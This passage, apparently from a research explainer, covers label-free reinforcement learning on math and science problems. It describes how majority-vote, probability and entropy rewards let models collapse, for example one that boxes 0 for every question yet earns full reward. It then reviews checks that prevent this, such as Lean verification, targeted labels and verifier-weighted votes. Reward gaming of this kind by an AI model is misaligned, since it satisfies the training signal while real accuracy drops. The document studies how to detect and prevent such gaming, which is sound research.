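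He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as or better than rewards from a correct answer key. Then accuracy on three competitions fell while the training reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one run dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. The number of rollouts and the size of the update batches affected when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

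Rahman and colleagues describe a Qwen2.5-3B policy that collapsed while training on science problems with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, it gave the answer 0 to quite different questions. In one response, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its boxed answer. That response got full reward because all the model's other responses to the problem also ended in 0.

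Other rewards based on the policy's own outputs failed in different ways. He and colleagues found that rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty, which rewards confident predictions at each word, was among the most stable rewards in their runs, but Rahman and colleagues found that it collapsed in every setting, once after about 200 steps. He and colleagues tuned each method separately, which may explain some of the difference.

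For these rewards, a small set of problems can be safer than a large one. He and colleagues report that training on small sets avoided collapse even when the majority answer was wrong on every problem. They think this is because a small set changes the policy only locally, while adding more problems shifts the whole policy and leads to collapse.

They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its first answer, right or wrong. Its answers to two problems changed from wrong to right, and its answer to one changed from right to wrong. Training on six other problems, where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, also corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. But these were the same two it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so they were unusually likely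 to improve. Two such problems are weak evidence that training on wrong answers helps in general.

He et al. propose counting the steps until majority-vote training collapses and using this number to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Training takes longer to collapse if the model's confident answers are usually correct. This is consistent with Rahman et al.'s claim that much depends on the model's earlier training.

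Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training without labels left single-attempt accuracy flat or higher. During that training, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

### A little outside checking

A small amount of outside information can prevent much of this damage. One method that Gupta and Joshi describe tests the majority answer with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. On three models, training with this method matched training with the correct answers in average score over nine benchmarks, with 35.40 against 35.56 in one case. Checking only the majority answer should also require few verdicts, because one proof can determine the reward for a whole group of rollouts.

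The proof checker, Lean, is practically exact, but the method first has to translate the problem and its answer into formal language, and Lean can't check whether the translation means the same as the original. Counting translation errors, the verdicts had a precision of 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong. Training on these verdicts still scored, on average, within a fraction of a point of training on the correct answer key.

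Labeling only some of the problems can also work if they are chosen well. In another study in the survey, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which ones to label, but not when they picked them at random. This is probably because most random labels go to problems where the majority answer is already right. In one study of MATH-500, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the questions. At that rate, 200 random labels among 1,000 problems would correct about 52 of the 260 wrong majority answers, while 200 perfectly targeted labels would correct 200.

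Random audits worked for Moya and colleagues, but in their task the same trick succeeded on every prompt, so auditing one prompt provided information about all the others. By contrast, a wrong majority answer on one problem may be unrelated to a wrong majority answer on the next.

Even a rather poor verifier can help if it only adjusts the weight of each vote. Gupta and Joshi cite a method whose tool-based verifier had a precision of 25% to 39%. Training with votes weighted by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The results got worse when the same verdicts were used to choose which responses could vote.

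A verifier with 30% precision can still be useful. If only 10% of responses are correct, a response it accepts is three times as likely to be correct as an average one. Suppose that in the plane puzzle, five of eight rollouts answer 1/100 and two answer 1/2. If the verifier accepts only the two correct rollouts and their votes count three times, 1/2 wins by six votes to five. If it instead accepts only one of the five wrong ones, 1/100 wins by seven to two, but it would have won without the verifier too. A strict filter, which counts only accepted responses, would have removed both correct answers from the vote in that second case.
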